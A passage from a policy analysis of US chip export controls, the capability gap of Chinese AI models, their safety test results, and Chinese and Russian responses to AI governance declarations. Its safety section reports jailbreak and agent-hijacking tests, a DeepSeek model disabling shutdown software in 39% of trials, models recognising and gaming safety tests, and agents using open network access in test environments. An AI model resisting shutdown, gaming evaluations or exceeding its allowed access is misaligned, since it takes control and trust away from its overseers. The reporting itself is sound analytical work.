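CAISI has taken some precautions against bias. It chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, such as that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI's agreement with CAISI on GLM-5.2 is also some evidence against bias, though the two institutes are close partners. The private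 benchmarks remain a problem because outsiders can't repeat those tests, but publishing the benchmarks would let developers train their models on the answers.

I think the capability results are broadly reliable, and Lutnick's conclusions from them are much less so.

### Why a steady lag proves so little

Suppose the best American score rises at a constant rate, and the best Chinese score rises at r times that rate. The lag then changes by 1 − r months each month. If controls held Chinese progress to 90% of the American pace, a seven-month lag would grow by 1.2 months a year and reach 9.4 months after two years. Even effective controls would therefore take a long time to change the lag by more than the noise in these estimates.

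The effect would also start late, because Chinese companies could keep using stockpiled chips and the H800s they had already bought, and a model takes months to train and release. Limits on chipmaking tools, the allies' main contribution, take even longer to affect models because they first have to reduce the number of good chips Chinese factories make. The fairest test of the November 2026 rule on rented chips will be models whose training begins after February 2027, few of which are likely to appear before the second half of that year.

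A steady lag means that r is 1, but we can't infer from it what r would have been without controls. If r would have been 1 anyway, the controls had no effect. If it would have been 1.2, China would have closed a seven-month gap in 35 months, and the controls prevented that. A narrowing lag doesn't show whether the controls worked either, since it might have narrowed faster without them. The British figures do rule out the strongest claim for the controls, that they stopped Chinese developers from catching up at all in hacking.

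We can estimate the missing r in one way by looking at a follower that faced no restrictions. The French developer Mistral could buy the chips that China could not, but its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 scored by DeepSeek's R1 from four months earlier. Access to chips is evidently not enough to keep up. But Mistral and DeepSeek also differ in money, staff and much else, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of chips.

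Supporters of the controls also have not agreed on how large a lag would count as success. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could comfortably slow down. None had a clear answer, Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Without a target set in advance, supporters can cite a wide gap as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as a reason to tighten them.

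The newest reports describe what looks more like the effect of a working restriction. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. It cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. A delay caused by a specific shortage is better evidence than a gap in scores, though so far the evidence is one report about one company. The article also gives the best American model 65 points on a widely used index and the best Chinese one 47. But the index had just changed its methods, and Chinese developers must have trained the models it ranks before the November rule took effect.

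### Copying, efficiency and models held back

American AI companies were also making their models harder to copy that autumn, so a wider gap in 2027 could have two causes. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can take much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

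The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much of the PRC’s apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Its report is a political document with a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

If distillation is important, it could produce a steady lag by itself. A developer that copies each new American model stays behind by about the time it takes to make the copy, however many chips it has. Distillation might also explain, as The Decoder suggests, why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the American models on ExploitBench. Public versions of American models block many requests for help with attacks, so a developer copying them would presumably collect few useful answers to such requests.

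Efficiency gains can hide a chip shortage in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used roughly 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 11 times as high. Yet GPT-5 scored only 2 points more. The shortage may have encouraged Moonshot to use less computation, in which case the controls affected its methods more than its results. Distillation may also account for some of the reduction.

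American companies sometimes limit access to their best models for safety or business reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. When they do, tests of public models understate the American lead. If American developers became more cautious and released models later, the gap between public models would shrink even without extra progress by Chinese developers.

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones in every independent comparison described here, usually by four to eight months, and by more on long practical tasks than on exam questions. The tests don't show how much of the gap came from export controls. They also can't separate the allies' contribution from the effects of rules the US made alone or of China's own limits on H200 imports.

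### How safe the Chinese models are

A country can fall behind in AI capabilities without becoming more careful about safety, so safety needs separate tests. In 2025, CAISI tried a common jailbreak on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

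GLM-5.2 did much better a year later. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded, and the model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it never refused when CAISI had it build working attacks step by step. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent such work either. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these results measure only how easily someone could misuse it through prompts alone.

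The institutes measured the hacking ability of the best American models with some safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers can't use them that way. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker Chinese model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

I doubt that GLM-5.2's better results are a sign that the Seoul commitments influenced Z.ai, which signed them as Zhipu and was the only Chinese company among the first signatories. Customers want agents that strangers can't hijack, which is reason enough to fix that problem, and Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards.

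There is less evidence on whether the models stay under human control. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that says it is independent, ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model released in October 2026, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo News, 2026). After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. It was safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, but it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

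Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* says that many Chinese developers also withhold details of their internal safety tests. The developers' technical papers describe agents that used network access left open in their test environments, and some that crashed internal systems, but no break-in at another organisation. American developers have disclosed more serious incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, but that may only mean they disclose more. The tests support the claim that leading Chinese models are easier to misuse than American ones, but they don't show which country's models are more likely to escape human control.

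## What China and Russia have said and done in response

The Chinese government has been writing its own principles, rules and technical standards for AI for years, and some closely resemble texts it later endorsed alongside the United States. To judge whether a declaration influenced a Chinese rule, one has to check which came first, whether the Chinese text cites the declaration, and whether a domestic motive explains the rule better. Leading Chinese models are easier to misuse than American ones, but that doesn't settle whether the declarations changed anything in China.

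### Xi's initiative and the 2025 action plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on October 18, 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative is a short list of principles that calls on governments to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI, match tests to a system's level of risk, and discuss an international AI body within the UN. It also calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

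Xi used almost the same words with Trump in Shenzhen three years later. A committee under China's science ministry had included the same idea in its ethical norms for AI in September 2021, before the initiative, so Xi was probably not conceding anything new to Trump.

In the same initiative, Beijing opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI, and objected to disrupting the AI supply chain. It was fairly clearly responding to Washington, which had been restricting China's chip supply for a year and had tightened its rules the day before Xi spoke.

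China published a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan on July 26, 2025, three days after Trump released his own AI Action Plan. Much of the 13-point Chinese plan concerns infrastructure, data, energy use and help for developing countries. On safety, Beijing proposed risk assessments, tests graded by risk, and sharing information about threats. The plan refers to UN agreements but not to Bletchley. Like most of the declarations, it has no deadlines and doesn't oblige developers to do anything. But Beijing already supported sharing information about threats 14 months before Bessent proposed the incident channel, so it may have accepted the channel for its own reasons.

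### A treaty organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Xi promoted WAICO at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn, saying it could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

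Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. Neither source lists a G7 country as a member.

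The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification on November 6, according to its published decision (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, Yicai's *外交部* (2026) reports. He also said that work remained to get the organisation running.

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, which makes it more formal than almost anything the United States has signed on AI. Its form is little indication of how demanding it is. The official summary gives WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and doesn't mention a duty to test models or report accidents. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), from a communications body based in Moscow, also lists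 wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. By November the foreign ministry was emphasising practical help for poorer countries more than guidelines.

Beijing argues that WAICO is needed because AI is moving fast while its governance is slow and fragmented, and because developing countries have too little say. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, makes this case. The complaint about representation is fair. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined.

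The complaint about fragmentation is harder to reconcile with founding another organisation. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules from outside the UN system, although Beijing says the UN should be the main channel. In the account given by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, but didn't connect it to Bletchley.

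### Which Chinese rules came first

Three provisions in declarations that China endorsed have close counterparts in Chinese regulation.

| Provision | Declaration | Chinese measure | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Bletchley, November 2023 | Interim rules on generative AI, August 2023 | The Chinese rule |
| Labels on AI-generated content | UN resolution, March 2024 | Rules on synthetic media, January 2023 | The Chinese rule |
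| Loss of control and help with weapons | Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | The declaration |

**Testing.** Under the interim rules, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A technical standard of February 2024 sets out how to test such a service. The company draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also tests the model on at least 300 questions it should answer, and the model must refuse no more than 5% of those.

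These tests are more exact than anything agreed at Bletchley, and a company that ignores them can lose access to the Chinese market. But most of the 31 risks the standard covers concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The interim rules also require services to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party would have wanted to control what chatbots told Chinese users even without the Bletchley summit.

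The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. This may help explain why DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with nearly all of CAISI's malicious requests in 2025 even though China has compulsory tests. A developer can pass a test of political answers without doing much to stop its model from helping a foreign user with a cyberattack.

In the UN resolution, governments encouraged tools such as watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated content. When it was adopted, China had already required labels on some synthetic media for more than a year. China extended the requirement in September 2025, when hidden labels in a file's data became compulsory as well as visible ones. Although the extension came after the resolution, it continued an existing policy, and China's long campaign against online rumours and fraud is enough to explain it.

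The third provision, on extreme risks, is the most likely to reflect foreign influence. A Chinese standards committee published the governance framework ten months after the Bletchley summit. It lists the dangers that people could lose control of advanced AI and that AI could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

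The committee presented the framework as a way of carrying out Xi's initiative and did not cite Bletchley. This is weak evidence against a connection, because a government might avoid crediting a foreign summit that had influenced it. But Chinese scientists may have prompted the framework instead. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, was already warning about extreme risks alongside Western colleagues in October 2023. At a major meeting in July 2024, party leaders then called for a system to supervise AI safety. The declaration may have made the subject more respectable in Beijing, though Yao and his colleagues could have done that without it. Even if Bletchley inspired the framework, it is guidance that developers can ignore, and there is no sign yet that it has made any of them delay a model.

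### Promises by Chinese developers

Pledges by Chinese companies resemble the foreign texts more closely. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later. None of the three published a safety framework by the February 2025 deadline.

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul AI summit, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of AI safety commitments. The AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close ties to the industry ministry, organised the pledge. The companies promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, and be more open about how they manage risks.

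The timing and wording make it likely that someone involved had read the Seoul text. The Chinese companies kept the practices that a competent developer might adopt anyway, but they did not make the text's most demanding promises, which were to define an intolerable level of risk and to hold back a model that exceeded it.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Some crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one. This is much closer to what the Seoul signatories promised, and it shows that Chinese researchers have taken up the idea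 of thresholds. But the laboratory is not one of China's leading commercial developers. It would be far better evidence if DeepSeek or Moonshot published similar limits and then postponed a model that exceeded them.

China has also set up a rough counterpart to the allied institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 around the Paris summit, links existing universities and research bodies. In its early months it mainly represented China in discussions abroad. Britain and the United States had founded their institutes more than a year earlier, so the Chinese organisers probably learned from them, at least that such a body is useful for representing a country at meetings.

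### Beijing's answers to American-led groups

The day after the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told a reporter who asked about it that there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Asked whether Xi would raise the declaration with Trump that week, she said only that the two sides were in contact about the meeting.

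Her answer repeated a line from Xi's 2023 initiative almost word for word. Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development* (2026) reported that another spokesman, Lin Jian, had used a version of it in July. Beijing has held this objection for years, but the objection does not suggest that this declaration hurt China or led to any new policy there.

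State media were blunter after the summit. On November 25 the state-run Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". Its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, by Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli, calls the declaration "not a safeguard of security, but a shackle on development". It argues that AI depends on open-source work, hardware made in several countries, and varied markets, and that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of customers.

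At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi warned against stretching the idea of national security in AI and against putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars. In June, Mao Ning had said that "AI should not be owned by major countries", as quoted in Anadolu's *China rejects AI rivalry, calls for cooperation as DeepSeek gains* (2026).

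American officials don't seem to have answered Mao's November comments directly, but their likely reply is clear from the declaration. VOA explains that the signatories want to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. If the group admitted everyone, it would have to share its plans for preventing theft with a government it suspects of stealing. The US government also points out that Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so a sale to a private Chinese firm might benefit China's military.

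The United States and China are partly talking about different things. The American reply is strong when applied to chips, chipmaking tools and the parameters of closed models, because a buyer can use them for almost any purpose and the seller can't easily get them back, but it is a weak reason to exclude China from discussions of accident reports or simple testing methods, which reveal little. China can point to its many models that anyone may download. But companies release open-weight models partly to win users from American rivals, and China gives up much less by releasing them than the United States would by sharing advanced chips.

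Zhang and Zhong's warning about costs is also more convincing than their conclusion. Exclusion does reduce sales for American companies such as Nvidia. But Zhang and Zhong don't address the fact that a government may still accept those losses if it thinks the technology would give a rival a military advantage.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and others called for slower AI development. On September 14 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the call and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that spreading talk of threats, provoking confrontation and competing maliciously would only disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

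Guo did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. He may have objected mainly to hearing China described as a threat alongside the proposal. Still, he could have welcomed a slower pace, but he called for AI to develop in an open and inclusive way. Beijing's safety texts also almost always pair safety with development, and a government that thinks it is behind has an obvious reason to dislike a pause.

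Trump has not tested this reluctance by offering to slow down, so Beijing loses nothing by refusing. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026).

### How far official words are evidence

Chinese officials' statements are good evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear, but China's conduct sometimes conflicts with them. On September 9 Mao Ning said that China had developed its AI through its own strength and that Washington should stop making baseless accusations, according to Sonsöz's *Çin'den ABD'ye çağrı*. Yet DeepSeek's founder had complained that the ban on advanced chips was his company's main problem. Xi has warned about stretching the concept of national security, but his own government reportedly feared that H200 chips contained hidden vulnerabilities.

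Statements deserve more trust when acting on them means giving something up or when outsiders can check them. For example, China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement, and Chinese companies must register their chatbots. A promise to keep AI under human control deserves less trust, because nobody has said what would count as breaking it. State newspapers are more reliable on what an official said than on whether it was true. US claims need the same caution, including Bessent's unwritten account of what Xi accepted in Shenzhen.

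### Russia

Russia matters much less than China here because it has no developer near the frontier and has faced American chip controls since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It did not attend the Bletchley summit and belongs to none of the allied testing or supply-chain groups. It also has not signed the Paris statement, the Political Declaration or the military summit texts.

Russia usually prefers groups in which the United States has no vote. Maxim Oreshkin, a senior official in Putin's office, signed the WAICO agreement. Russia also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose leaders agreed to coordinate AI rules and technical standards while respecting national sovereignty, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They also wanted a balance between development and security, China's usual formula. The text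 leaves each government free to regulate its own developers as it likes.

Russia has been more obstructive than China on military AI. Only Russia and North Korea voted against a resolution on AI in the military domain that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that any talks belong in a UN forum in Geneva. That forum works by consensus, so Russia can block a result.

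Russian companies, including the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit.

Putin, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about 90 minutes, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). Their joint declaration has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. The full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The Greek news site Newsbomb listed AI among the important subjects the leaders left out.

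Trump and Putin may have discussed AI anyway. Trump told Fox News that the conversation at the leaders' dinner the night before had been mostly about AI, according to Ta Nea's *Σύνοδος APEC* (2026). But the dinner was for the whole Asia-Pacific group, and nobody has reported a Russian commitment from it. Putin's separate talks with Trump were mainly about Ukraine, his aide Yuri Ushakov said. Analysts had not expected the summit to change the disputes over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), and Russia took on no new AI obligations in Shenzhen.
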